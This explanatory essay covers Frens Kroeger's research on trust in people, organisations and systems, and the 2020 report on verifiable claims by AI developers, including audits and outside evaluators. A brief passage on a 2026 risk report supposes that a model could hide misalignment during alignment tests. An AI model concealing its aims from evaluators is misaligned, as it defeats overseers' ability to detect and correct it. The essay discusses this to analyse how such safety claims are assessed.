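# Frens Kroeger on trust research and verifiable claims in AI development

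## Who Frens Kroeger is and what trust researchers study

Frens Kroeger is a trust researcher at Coventry University in England. He studies how people come to have confidence in things they cannot check, especially impersonal systems and institutions. In recent years he has extended this work to technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). Readers of the AI literature are most likely to know him from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report he wrote with 58 others on how AI developers could back up claims about their own systems. AI safety is not his field, and AI takes up a fairly small part of what he has written.

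### Post and publications

Frens Kroeger is an assistant professor of trust research, at senior lecturer level, in Coventry University's Centre for Trust, Peace and Social Relations, according to *Frens Kroeger* (2023), a profile on the site of REPHRAIN, a British research centre for protecting people online. He studied at Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, and has taught in the UK, Germany, Switzerland and Japan. Most of his work concerns trust in impersonal systems. He later turned to technology and security, which involved work with several large technology companies, unnamed in the profile.

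Sources disagree about his title. *The future of trust in artificial intelligence*, an undated industry report from the software company Kainos, thanks him as "Professor", and the byline of his June 2021 magazine article, *Security and public trust* (Kroeger, 2021), gives him "a research professorship". But *Britain at risk of home-grown terrorism, according to leading trust academic* (2021), published by his employer, Coventry University, in April 2021, calls him an assistant professor, and REPHRAIN still did so in October 2023. Assistant professor is therefore the safer title, at least up to October 2023, though a later promotion is possible. The centre has since changed its name, and Coventry University's website now calls it the *Centre for Peace and Security*.

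His work on AI and automation fits into a short list:

- September 2019: a bibliography of research on trust in AI for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. Kroeger was one of nine evaluators.
- By 2020: a research project on trust in autonomous vehicles, with Kroeger as the only investigator on the project page, Coventry University's *Trusting Technology with Your Life*.
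- 2020: *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, with 58 co-authors.
- 2020: a four-page essay on trust in technology for a Cambridge collection, the Trust & Technology Initiative's *Digital Future(s)* (2020).
- July 2022: an experiment on how explanations affect trust, by Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues, *Social Explainability of AI*, for a workshop in Vienna.
- 2022: a review of what researchers mean by trust in AI, by Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*.

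This record is small and scattered. Kroeger wrote only the Cambridge essay alone, and it deals more with technology in general than with AI. His writing on AI is mostly co-authored, with two, five or fifty-eight other people.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In the Trust & Technology Initiative essay, Kroeger describes trust as a "confident positive expectation" about a mechanism that remains opaque to the person who depends on it. For example, a patient trusts a surgeon she has just met if she confidently expects the operation to go well, even though she cannot judge his technique or watch him while she is under anaesthetic. Kroeger argues that all technology rests on trust in this sense, because most users do not know how it works and do not need to.

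Many other researchers start from a slightly different definition. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The two definitions usually agree, since a patient who expects a good result will be willing to have surgery. They differ when she has little choice. With a burst appendix, she may consent to surgery, and so accept the risk, without much confidence in the surgeon. Neither definition equates trust with use. Kroeger complains that many studies intended to measure trust actually measure whether people adopt a technology, although people can adopt a technology without fully trusting it, or decline to use one they trust.

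A surgeon is trustworthy if he has the qualities that would make the patient's trust deserved, whatever she thinks of him. Trust and trustworthiness can therefore exist without each other. For example, a patient may leave a careful but brusque surgeon for a charming colleague with a bad record. Kroeger makes the same point about machines. Technology that works flawlessly can fail because the public rejects it, and deeply flawed technology can spread across the world because people wrongly trust it. He considers the second outcome potentially worse.

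This is why "more trust" is a poor goal on its own. If a hospital sends its surgeons on a course in bedside manner, patients will probably trust them more, but the surgery itself will not change. Patients need calibrated trust, meaning trust in proportion to the evidence that the surgeon deserves it. Sometimes that means trusting a surgeon less than they do now.

Distrust is more than a lack of trust. A patient who knows nothing about her surgeon merely lacks trust, and a good first meeting may supply it. If she has heard that he once hid a botched operation, she starts out suspicious, and his reassurances may even count against him. Knowles and colleagues describe distrust as this kind of active stance, which evidence of trustworthiness does not easily undo.

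Kroeger applied the same distinction to politics in 2021, when he argued that British governments treat trust as a communication problem. He said that polished messages without action behind them win trust briefly but create distrust in the long run. He wanted trustworthiness built into everything government does. He also wanted proportional representation, because he thinks first-past-the-post voting rewards polarisation.

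### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In the model of Mayer and colleagues, people judge trustworthiness by three qualities. Ability is competence in the matter at hand, so the surgeon must be able to do this operation, and his skill at other tasks is irrelevant. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, so he recommends surgery because the patient needs it rather than for the fee. Integrity is adherence to principles that she finds acceptable, such as telling patients the truth about complication rates.

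Benevolence and integrity are easy to confuse. A surgeon who moves a friend up the waiting list shows her benevolence but little integrity. A surgeon who follows every rule but does not care what happens to the patient shows integrity but little benevolence. The model also accounts for the patient's own disposition, since some people are more willing than others to trust anyone.

Because a program has no goodwill, Kroeger and colleagues apply this to software by looking at the people and purposes behind it. Ability means whether an algorithm can do what it is supposed to do. Benevolence concerns the purposes of the particular application, and integrity concerns the values that guided its development and deployment. There is some evidence that ordinary users also think this way. Knowles and colleagues cite research in which people treated Facebook as a "quasi-person" and judged it on paired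 human and technical qualities: competence with functionality, integrity with reliability, and benevolence with helpfulness. But Facebook is a single social network with a famous parent company and founder, so it is hard to say how far the finding applies to a credit-scoring model whose maker nobody has heard of.

### Trust in persons and trust in systems

The patient has known the surgeon for ten minutes, and most of her confidence comes from medical schools, licensing, the hospital that hired him, and the inspectors who visit it. Kroeger and colleagues use this same example. They write that for centuries people relied on personal knowledge to decide who might operate on them, whereas today they let certified strangers do it. Trust in an impersonal system or institution, rather than in a known person, is called system trust.

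The distinction comes from sociology. In a study of its history, Morgner traces it to the German sociologists Georg Simmel and Niklas Luhmann, and counts Luhmann, James Coleman and Anthony Giddens as its main users. Luhmann's *Trust and Power* has a chapter each on personal trust and system trust, and treats trust in general as a way to reduce complexity. The patient cannot think through everything that might go wrong between the waiting room and the recovery ward. Trust lets her set most of those possibilities aside, and she could not act otherwise.

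Giddens, a British sociologist, took up the theme in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990). He argued that modern life depends on expert systems, bodies of technical knowledge that laypeople rely on without mastering. Trusting a person means having faith in their honesty or affection, while trusting an expert system means having faith that its principles are correct without knowing what they are. For example, a patient who doesn't know how anaesthesia works assumes that the profession has got it right.

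In the Trust & Technology Initiative essay, Kroeger holds that an algorithm, its purpose and the organisation that runs it each have their own counterparts of ability, benevolence and integrity, and that trust in one is connected in complicated ways to trust in the others. This conflicts with what follows if system trust is chiefly faith in correct principles. In that case, trust in a system should rest almost entirely on something like ability, and benevolence and integrity should matter only in the surgeon as a person. The hospital example favours Kroeger, because patients do ask whether a hospital puts its budget before their care, and that is a question about the institution's benevolence.

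Trust research is young as an organised field. Luhmann (2000) complained at the start of *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, an essay first printed in 1988, that trust had never been a topic of mainstream sociology. By 2020 Kroeger could point to dedicated conferences, chairs and research centres. AI has since become a main concern of trust researchers. Krueger, Riedl and colleagues (2025), in *A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era*, urge researchers to work on it across disciplines. Roger Mayer, of the 1995 model, is among the paper's fifteen authors. Its first author is Frank Krueger, not Frens Kroeger.

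### The Partnership on AI bibliography

Kroeger's first listed work on AI was an attempt to find out what researchers in the area meant by trust. The Partnership on AI had set up an expert group on collaboration between humans and AI systems, with about thirty members, which first met in November 2018. Members submitted texts they thought relevant, and the group removed any text that at least two members independently objected to. Knowles and colleagues, who belonged to the group's active core, report that 78 texts remained, most of them academic. The collection leaned heavily towards explainability, the effort to make an AI system's workings understandable, so the group decided to add social science work on trust. As a result, some of the texts don't mention AI and others don't mention trust.

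Knowles, Richards and Kroeger tagged the texts by theme, mainly from their abstracts, and gave most texts more than one tag. The Partnership on AI's resulting overview, *Human-AI Collaboration* (2019), lists 61 texts on what trust is, 50 on how to promote it, 29 on what is being trusted (a robot, a website, a company), and only 13 on the effects of trust. As a check, two members of the project tagged the articles by main and secondary theme, and they chose the same main theme for 48% of them. This is better than the 25% expected by chance with four equally common tags, but it is still low, which suggests that the themes overlap or that the abstracts were vague about their subject. Kroeger later recalled that most of the papers dealt with virtually unrelated problems.

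The overview also criticises an argument that its contributors found throughout the literature, that explanations will show people an AI system deserves trust and that people will then use it. Both steps are doubtful. Explanations of a system's internal logic sometimes raise experts' confidence, but simplified versions for other people have not generally been shown to help. People also often use technology they do not trust. The contributors also objected to the assumption that more trust is always better, and proposed instead that people should be able to judge for themselves which systems to trust and for which purposes.

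Three years later, Knowles and colleagues turned the exercise into a classification scheme. They sorted the literature by five questions and found three broad answers to each.

| Question | Answers found in the literature |
|---|---|
| Who trusts? | Users of the AI; subjects, whom its decisions affect; controllers, who build, buy, monitor or regulate it |
| In what? | The technology; the organisation behind it; structures such as laws and oversight |
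| On what basis? | Understanding; social judgement of the people involved; feeling |
| With what aim? | To gain trust, to maintain it, or to restore it |
| Why does it matter? | For better decisions; for uptake and other practical benefits; for its own sake |

Five questions with three answers each give 243 combinations, and two papers "on trust in AI" may have no answers in common. A study of whether doctors rely sensibly on a diagnostic program provides little evidence about whether benefit claimants trust the agency that scores them.

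The three then applied the scheme to the 2018 to 2021 proceedings of the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They found 57 papers that discussed trust in a relevant way, about a quarter of the total, and none needed a new category. That is mildly reassuring about the scheme, although the people who devised it also did the sorting. Ten of the 23 papers on fairness were about trust in the technology itself, even though the people affected by an algorithm mostly can't assess it and may not know it exists. Knowles and colleagues expected more attention to the structures that could check the technology for them, as licensing checks surgeons for patients. They were also surprised to find so little about regulators, even among the papers on accountability.

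The 2019 overview had already listed the same gap among its seven findings. Institutional trust, its term for system trust, was underrepresented, even though people without technical knowledge may have little else to rely on when they encounter an AI system. By then, Kroeger had been publishing for seven years on how that kind of trust forms.

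## How people come to trust systems and institutions

Kroeger's theory starts with companies rather than technology. In *Trusting Organizations*, Kroeger (2012) asked whether one organisation can trust another, or whether only the people inside them can. To check his ideas, he conducted 21 interviews, each lasting one to two and a half hours, with senior executives at large British book publishers and some of their outside partners. The interviews are enough to see whether the theory fits publishing, but not to show how common its patterns are elsewhere.

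### From a person to an organisation

Trust in a company lies somewhere between trust in a friend and trust in money. People who trust money seldom look for an alternative to it, but they do compare companies, and they can test one before they commit much. A publisher unsure of a printer can send it a small job and go to a rival next time if the books come back crooked. Kroeger describes trusting an organisation as making yourself vulnerable to people who act under its guidance, because of what you know about its habits, incentives and norms.

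Outsiders meet a company only through its representatives, and Kroeger wanted to know how trust in a representative becomes trust in the company. Giddens had called the face-to-face conduct by which representatives create trust in the system itself "facework". Kroeger complained that nearly every study of trust in organisations cited Giddens's passage on facework, but that hardly anyone had analysed it in two decades.

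Kroeger's own explanation depends on how the outsider interprets good conduct. Suppose an editor gets an author's royalties corrected within a day. The author may credit the editor's character and trust only the editor, or she may conclude that the publisher treats its authors this way, and then some of her trust passes to the publisher. He calls this role-based trust. Trust also passes from the publisher to its other staff, so when the author later meets the publicist, she will start with some confidence in him.

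Representatives can't earn trust for their organisation by following a script. In Kroeger's terms, borrowed from figure skating, the organisation sets the "compulsory figures" and the representative adds a "free skate". People want to see personal commitment, which someone who only does the job as described doesn't show. Yet outsiders often can't tell the two parts apart, so a gifted editor may make a careless publisher look better than it is. A bad editor damages trust in the publisher even if the author can see that he is untypical, because the publisher chose to send him. The theory therefore explains how trust arises whether or not the organisation deserves it.

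Representatives also do not always want to pass the trust on. Editors in the study often owed their success to close relationships with one or more bestselling authors, and authors quite often followed an editor to a competitor. Senior executives confirmed that these ties gave editors a lot of power in the company. A publisher can restrict what its editors may decide, but this may backfire, because authors trust an editor who has some independence, and an editor under suspicion has less reason to speak well of the firm.

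### How trust outlasts the people who built it

An organisation can also trust others. To explain how, Kroeger relies on the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, who explained how habits turn into institutions. Two people find a way of working that suits them both, such as payment in advance. They repeat it because that saves effort, and each comes to expect it of the other. Then a new colleague arrives and learns it as the way things are done. This knowledge is fairly loose. It includes a rough idea of what counts as a sign of trust, such as doing more than required for a partner, and each person fills in the rest.

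Kroeger's best example comes from a production director who described the trust between her publishing house and its main printer. It had begun soon after the Second World War and had grown over sixty to seventy years, longer than anyone had worked at either firm. Three other interviewees agreed, including the printer's former sales director. The example illustrates the idea well but is rather weak evidence, because people at both firms had reason to tell a flattering story about the partnership, and a printer can also keep a customer for decades through good prices or inertia. Kroeger considers whether an organisation can literally "trust" to be largely a question of definition. He cares more that the history of a relationship continues to shape what people do after the people who began it have left.

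Kroeger doesn't think lasting trust is always good, either. Some managers in central departments such as production wanted to replace the old personal relationships with a more formal approach, and used the training of new staff to push it through. He describes this as a struggle over who controls trust. He also warns that old patterns of trust can preserve someone's power long after the original reason for it has gone. Such power is hard to challenge because most people think trust is good.

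### From organisations to whole systems

Kroeger's *Facework* (2017) extended the idea to expert systems. He found that researchers had confused two meanings of "facework". The sociologist Erving Goffman had used the word in the 1950s for what people do to keep up the image they have claimed for themselves, while Giddens used it for conduct that builds trust in a system. A surgeon does facework in Goffman's sense when he laughs off a stumble in the corridor, and in Giddens's sense when he takes a patient through the hospital's safety checks.

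Under the formal definition in Kroeger's paper, facework translates trust in persons into trust in an institutional system when people see that the system's representatives draw on its rules and resources while using their own judgement. Knowles and Richards quote this definition in full in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021). Both are computing researchers who later joined Kroeger for the 2022 review of research on trust in AI.

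Those rules and resources come in three forms, which Kroeger takes from Giddens: symbols, norms and power. Symbols include the white coat by which patients recognise a doctor. Norms lose their force if nobody punishes those who break them. Representatives need power to do their jobs, but as Knowles and Richards summarise Kroeger, people trust more readily when the system keeps that power in check than when they have to rely on the kindness of powerful individuals. Observers draw conclusions about the system from all three, even when nobody is trying to impress them, as when a patient overhears two nurses joking about a skipped safety check.

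Trust in a system can also become excessive. In *The development, escalation and collapse of system trust* (2015), Kroeger used the financial crisis to sketch how this happens. Trust escalates "vertically" when people place too much of it in a system, and "horizontally" when more and more people come to trust the system. These spirals appear stable but can collapse, because system trust is more distant than trust between people and lacks some of its safeguards. For example, a local bank manager may hear that a borrower has lost his job, while an investor abroad who owns a small share of ten thousand mortgages sees only a credit rating. Kroeger concludes that impersonal rules meant to make trust unnecessary may increase the risk to the system. His paper is a theoretical outline, so it describes how trust could have contributed to the crisis but does not measure how much it did.

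Much of this goes back to Luhmann. Kroeger (2019), in *Unlocking the treasure trove*, marked the fiftieth anniversary of Luhmann's book on trust by asking what researchers could still learn from it. He covered five themes: why trust matters, trust in persons and in systems, trust and distrust, trust as something social, and trust and power. On each theme, he found that researchers had widely adopted some of Luhmann's ideas and neglected others. He also argued that they can use these ideas without accepting Luhmann's general theory of social systems. His own 2012 paper had done this by combining Luhmann's system trust with ideas from Giddens, Berger and Luckmann.

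### Who trusts what, and in what respect?

In *What is trust in technology?*, a 2020 essay for the Trust & Technology Initiative, Kroeger mainly criticizes other people's research. He says that many researchers treat the technology as the interesting part and assume everybody already knows what trust is. Some give conference talks that mention "trust" in the title, introduction and conclusion but are otherwise about something else, such as security or risk. He also criticizes the tendency to confuse trust with adoption. He thinks such confusion can do real harm, because someone who tries to increase trust without a clear idea of what it is may help an untrustworthy technology spread.

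Kroeger wants every study to specify, at a minimum, who trusts what and in what respect. He admits that this may look trivial, but in his work on autonomous vehicles he often came across surveys of what percentage of people in a country trust them, which can mean several things. A driver may trust the car to keep her safe without trusting anyone to keep her travel data private. Cyclists and pedestrians, who didn't choose the car, also need it to be safe for them. A car that always protected its occupants at everyone else's expense might deserve the driver's trust but not the cyclist's. Insurers want to know who is liable after a crash, and rental companies may mostly care about reliability and cost.

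His other example is an algorithm that makes recommendations about bail. Such a program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss the trial or commit another crime if released. People who distrust it may have quite different worries:

- They may distrust the code, for example because its developers trained it on bad data.
- They may distrust the purpose, because they think that nobody should use a statistical score to decide who stays in jail.
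- They may distrust the agency, because they suspect that it wants to lock up more people and is using the score as a "pseudo-objective justification".

Better data would help with the worry about the code, but it would do nothing for a defendant who distrusts the agency. A more accurate program might even make matters worse in his eyes by giving the agency better cover. It also matters who is being asked to trust the score, because a judge can compare it with her own experience of similar cases, while the defendant has only his own case and much more to lose.

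A global survey published in 2025 supports Kroeger's complaint about studies that treat adoption as trust. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 66% used AI regularly, while 46% were willing to trust it. So at least 20% used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

The 46% figure is harder to interpret. It covers the general public, from enthusiastic chatbot users to people who have only encountered AI when a company rejected their job application. "AI systems" could mean the software, the company behind it or the laws that apply to it. A single percentage also doesn't show in what respect people trust AI, although the survey's more detailed results help a little by showing that people had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety and ethics. The figure is a reasonable measure of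 general mood, and repeating the question would show whether that mood was changing. But a hospital couldn't use it to predict whether its patients will accept a particular diagnostic program. It also doesn't show whether 46% is too high or too low, because that depends on how far the systems deserve trust.

### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Some philosophers would reject the survey's question. Bareis (2024), in *The trustification of AI*, quotes Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that her old car was "reliable rather than trustworthy", because one can only trust things that have wills. Others with similar views say that trust involves goodwill and the possibility of betrayal. A driver may be furious when her car breaks down, but the car hasn't betrayed her. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, reports that several AI ethicists use such arguments against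 the phrase "trustworthy AI".

Kroeger answers that algorithms, purposes and organisations have their own analogues of ability, benevolence and integrity. This works well for organisations, because a bail agency can be good or bad at its job, care about defendants or not, and keep or break its own rules. It works less well for the code. The code's ability is clear enough, since its predictions are right or wrong, but it is hard to describe its benevolence without mentioning the people who designed or used it. The version Kroeger and his co-authors used in 2022 avoids this problem by looking for benevolence and integrity in the purposes and values behind the software. Jones could accept most of that, because the only wills involved are human.

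The dispute is partly about words, since Kroeger's definition allows for trust in a car, while Jones would call that reliance. But there is also a real difference between a failure that wrongs somebody and one that doesn't. A driver whose brakes fail through ordinary wear has been unlucky, but if the manufacturer knew of a fault and hid it, she has every right to feel betrayed by the manufacturer. A theory that considered only the car would miss this difference, and Kroeger's test question is a good way to identify it.

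Several other writers have reached similar positions. *Keep Trusting* treats trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a common core. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, extend trust to technical artefacts by analogy, as Kroeger does. They add that trustworthiness belongs to a whole network, in which people still play a fundamental role, rather than to the artefact alone.

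In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that did little more than turn people's statements back into questions, and he was struck by how emotionally they responded to it. Bareis concludes that people can treat a machine as a "quasi-other" and form expectations of it much as they would of a person. The responses to ELIZA are good evidence that people can trust machines in something like the personal sense, but they are no evidence that ELIZA deserved that trust.

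The disagreement continued in 2026. Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026) began *The epistemologies of trust* from a discussion among heads of research institutes at George Washington University. They argue that people disagree about what "trustworthy AI" means because they hold different worldviews, and they describe four. Technocrats treat trust as something to measure. A relational view bases it on agency and a social contract, a critical view sets it against power, and a pragmatic view consists of "pedestrian verification". Joubin herself takes the relational view. According to the university's Elliott School, she sees trust as a dynamic and not as a simple property of a machine. Kroeger would mostly share this view, although his 2012 paper also discusses power at length. Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues recommend a pluralistic approach that accepts the contradictions. That seems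 sensible for a research field, but a judge still has to decide how much weight to give a bail score.

### Trust through enforced rules

Knowles and Richards share Kroeger's interest in institutions but object more strongly to crediting machines with ability, benevolence and integrity, which they find "oddly anthropomorphic". They also think that the model of Mayer and colleagues doesn't work for the general public, even if it works for experts. In the model, people judge someone's trustworthiness, decide whether to take the risk, and then act. But most people lack the expertise to judge an AI system and don't know what the risks are. Often they can't refuse it either, because a bank or an employer has already decided to use it.

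So Knowles and Richards conclude that members of the public don't need to trust individual AI systems. They need to trust "AI-as-an-institution", Knowles and Richards's term for the rules for AI and the means of enforcing them. This institution is distinct from the companies that build AI, which are subject to it. Developers would document their systems in a standard form, expert auditors would examine the documents, and regulators would have the power to act on the findings. Over time, their decisions would build up into something like case law. On this view, the public distrusts AI mainly because it senses that such protections are missing, not because it doesn't understand the technology.

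They then use Kroeger's concept of facework to say how the people in charge should behave. They recommend announcing openly when someone has found and withdrawn a harmful system, and explaining how strict a certificate is. They warn against hiding failures, making grand promises, or letting every company certify itself. They also think it is harmful to explain to the public how an AI system works, because this implies that people have to judge the system for themselves when the institution should have done it for them. This last claim is a prediction from theory that an experiment could test.

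In Kroeger's own account, facework happens between people who meet, and it depends on the "free skate", the personal commitment that shows the representative is sincere. Most of Knowles and Richards's examples, however, are announcements and certificates. In Kroeger's terms these are nearly all compulsory figures, so his 2012 paper gives little reason to expect them to win much trust by themselves. They might still win trust if people saw regulators punish someone, but that trust would be based on a record of enforcement and would not need facework.

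Kroeger's 2015 paper raises a more serious difficulty. Finance had rules, auditors and rating agencies before the crisis, and many investors relied on them instead of looking at the loans. A certificate for AI could likewise lead people to stop asking questions. Knowles and Richards call for competent auditors with real powers, which would reduce this danger, but the public can't judge the auditors any better than it can judge the algorithms. Bareis finds the same problem in the European Union's AI Act, which requires an assessment of high-risk systems, in some cases by the provider and in others by a third party. He writes that users will "simply have to trust" whoever carries it out.

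## The 2020 report on verifiable claims and Kroeger's part in it

A company that develops AI can promise to be careful, but hardly anyone outside the company can check whether it is. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ten ways to make such promises easier to check, including audits by outside bodies. Kroeger's part in the report seems to have been small.

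### Kroeger's place among the authors

Kroeger is listed 43rd of the 59 authors. The first five, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jasmine Wang, Haydn Belfield and Gretchen Krueger, contributed equally, and the other 54 are listed roughly in order of contribution. According to a footnote, contributions included writing, research and review for one or more sections, and some authors also contributed through a workshop in April 2019 or through discussions. Individual contributions are not specified. According to the same footnote, authors other than the first five do not necessarily endorse everything in the report.

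Crediting Kroeger with any particular passage would be a guess, even for the passages on trust, which is his subject. The chapter on institutions is closest to his own work, and it does not mention him. It would also be wrong to quote the ten recommendations as his views, because he may agree with all of them or may have commented on only a few pages.

### From principles to claims

By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles. Brundage and colleagues considered this a useful first step, because a company that publishes principles accepts that others may judge it by them. But the principles aren't binding, and it is often unclear what they require in practice. Outsiders usually can't see whether a company follows them, which has led to accusations of "ethics washing". A company that does behave well can't prove it, and may start cutting corners if it suspects that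 its competitors already are.

Brundage and colleagues propose verifiable claims as the remedy. These are statements precise enough to be shown false, which people can assess using evidence and arguments. A company's statement that "We delete uploaded documents within 30 days" is verifiable because a single document found on day 31 would refute it, whereas it is hard to think of anything the company would accept as disproof of "We respect your privacy." The evidence will rarely give certainty, and Brundage and colleagues mostly use "verification" to mean showing that a claim is likely or unlikely to be true. This is looser than what computer scientists call "formal verification", a mathematical proof that a program does what it should.

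Their ten recommendations each address something that makes claims hard to check:

| Area | Recommendation | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Set up a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits | Outsiders can't see private information |
| Institutions | Run red team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, and share the methods | Developers overlook risks in their own systems |
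| Institutions | Try out bounties for people who find bias or safety problems | Outsiders have little reason to look |
| Institutions | Share more information about AI incidents | Companies prefer to report successes |
| Software | Set standards for audit trails, the logs of how people built and ran a system, in safety-critical uses | There is no record to check a claim against |
| Software | Support research on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, for use in audits | Many models are "black boxes" |
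| Software | Develop and share tools for privacy-preserving machine learning | Most developers lack the skills |
| Hardware | Build security features into AI chips, or agree on how to use secure hardware | Claims about privacy and security are hard to back up |
| Hardware | Measure the computing power behind one project in great detail | Claims about computing power are hard to compare |
| Hardware | Increase public funding for academics' computing power | Academics can't test what industry claims |

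Some of the recommendations are very modest. The first is only to set up a task force to research the options, and a single lab could fulfil the ninth by trying it. Others put the burden on the wrong people. A company that reports an incident suffers the embarrassment while its competitors benefit from the lesson, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party collect the reports and remove the names. They also warn that interpretability research could create unjustified trust if it produces clear explanations of systems that nobody really understands.

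The privacy tools show how a technical method can support a claim. Suppose a researcher asks employees whether they have ever stolen from work. Each employee secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but the researcher can still estimate how many have stolen. If a share *p* of the employees have stolen, the share who answer yes should be *p*/2 + 1/4, so 40% yes answers imply that about 30% have stolen. Differential privacy, one of the methods in the report, similarly adds random noise to data.

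Differential privacy guarantees less than most people would assume. It hides whether a particular person is in the data, but it doesn't stop anyone from drawing conclusions about her from the totals. If the survey shows that nearly everyone in the warehouse steals, it damages the reputation of even a worker who never took part. A company could therefore make a true claim about privacy that its customers misunderstand. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want to know who is in a position to check a claim, not only whether someone could in theory.

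### Checking one promise

For audits, Brundage and colleagues point to the Claims, Arguments and Evidence method, which engineers use in safety-critical industries. The auditor divides a broad claim into subclaims and asks for evidence for each. The arguments explain why the evidence supports each subclaim and why the subclaims together support the main claim.

One promise that a developer might make is to keep to its own published rules on the use of data. This is too vague to audit as it stands. Suppose the developer runs a translation service for confidential documents. A version that an auditor could work with is: "In 2026 we did not train any model on customers' documents, and we deleted every document within 30 days." It has at least four subclaims:

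- **The documents stay in one storage system.** The auditor needs a map of the company's systems and records of network traffic. She can also upload marked documents of her own and follow where they go.
- **No training run read from that storage.** She needs logs of every program and person that opened the files, and a list of the data behind each model the company trained that year.
- **Deletion works, including in backups.** She needs the deletion logs, and on day 31 she can search for her marked documents.
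- **The logs are complete and unaltered.** She needs to know who is able to edit them, and ideally there is a copy that the company can't change.

The argument is that no model can have learned from the documents if they never left the storage and no training run read from it. It fails if one engineer copied some files to a laptop, so the auditor should also check who had permission to do that. The fourth subclaim is probably the weakest, and the other three depend on it. She could also test the finished models for odd phrases from her marked documents. If a model reproduces one, she has refuted the claim, but if none does, she has learned fairly little, because models don't repeat everything they were trained on.

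Even a perfect result would show only that the company kept its own rules. If those rules allowed it to sell the documents to advertisers, it could sell them and still pass.

Companies now use this kind of structure for much larger claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The third of the eight numbered claims in its argument is that severe misalignment that is present across situations and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it, drawn from experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately bad training processes, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. All four are weaker than the main claim, with two at "unlikely" and two at "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they are reasonably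 independent. If a model could hide misalignment during the tests, and earlier models could have done so too, at least two of the subclaims fail together.

### What the report means by trust

Brundage and colleagues use "trust" in a deliberately narrow sense. One party trusts another when it gains confidence in the other's claims because of evidence about those claims or related ones. A developer "earns" trust by providing evidence, and is "trustworthy" if it routinely provides enough. In an appendix, they refer to broader definitions, including those of Mayer and colleagues and the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who in 1988 treated trust as the probability one person assigns to another person acting in a certain way. Brundage and colleagues also state there that the report adds nothing new to the theory of trust.

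The narrow sense of trustworthiness suits a report about evidence, but under it a company that published excellent evidence that its product was dangerous would count as trustworthy. Brundage and colleagues accept that trustworthiness also depends on a developer's values, on whether it involves the people its systems affect, and on whether those people can get redress. They add that not all important claims can be verified, and that it matters greatly which laws exist and whether anyone enforces them.

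Kroeger's definition of trust is about confidence in things that remain opaque. By that definition, an audit only shifts the customers' trust from the developer to the auditor.

The report's comparison with air travel fits Kroeger's definition of trust better than its own. Brundage and colleagues write that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety. This describes system trust well, but almost no passengers have seen any evidence for the manufacturer's claims. They assume that somebody competent has. Kroeger could have written the comparison, as could anyone else who had read Giddens.

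Brundage and colleagues add that recent crashes show even such a system needs constant vigilance. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing. Passengers had trusted the system more than it deserved, and they had no practical way of knowing this.

### Third-party auditing

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private, including trade secrets, personal data, and details that would help someone misuse a system. But they can also use these reasons as a convenient excuse to avoid scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues think outside auditors could resolve much of this conflict between privacy and scrutiny. An auditor with secure access to the private information could tell the public whether a claim is accurate without publishing all of it.

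The 2020 report describes four forms that auditing could take. The auditor could be an independent body with government-backed powers to police and punish, several agencies entirely within government, or private expert organisations. A company could also audit itself and publish some of the results, but this isn't third-party auditing.

An audit is only informative if a false claim would probably fail it. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 60% chance that a company's privacy claim is true, and a good auditor passes 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If the claim passes, she should now be about 83% confident in it, because (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30) ≈ 0.83. But if the auditor wants to please the company and passes 90% of false claims instead of 30%, the same result should raise her confidence only to about 61%. If she doesn't know which kind of auditor did the audit,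 she can't tell how much a pass should raise her confidence.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments, civil society and others to hold the auditors accountable. They hope reputation will help, as it does in financial accounting, where firms prefer credible auditors. Reputation helps only up to a point, since Arthur Andersen's did not stop it from approving Enron's accounts. Brundage and colleagues also consider licensing auditors, but doubt that one licence could cover a field as varied as AI.

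Auditing also needs funding, which could come from the companies under audit, the large firms in the industry, or taxpayers. One option is a "regulatory market", in which the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a certain level of safety, and private bodies compete to design the oversight that achieves it. Brundage and colleagues regard private auditing as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement for it.

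### Outside checks in 2026

In 2026 two leading developers began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, on terms the developers had agreed to voluntarily. As recently as November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described a system in which the company reviewed and approved whatever outside assessors wanted to publish.

Anthropic went furthest on access. In October it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving employee-like access to a team of six from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It compared the team to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's reasoning is close to that of the 2020 report. It wants to be accountable,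 but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

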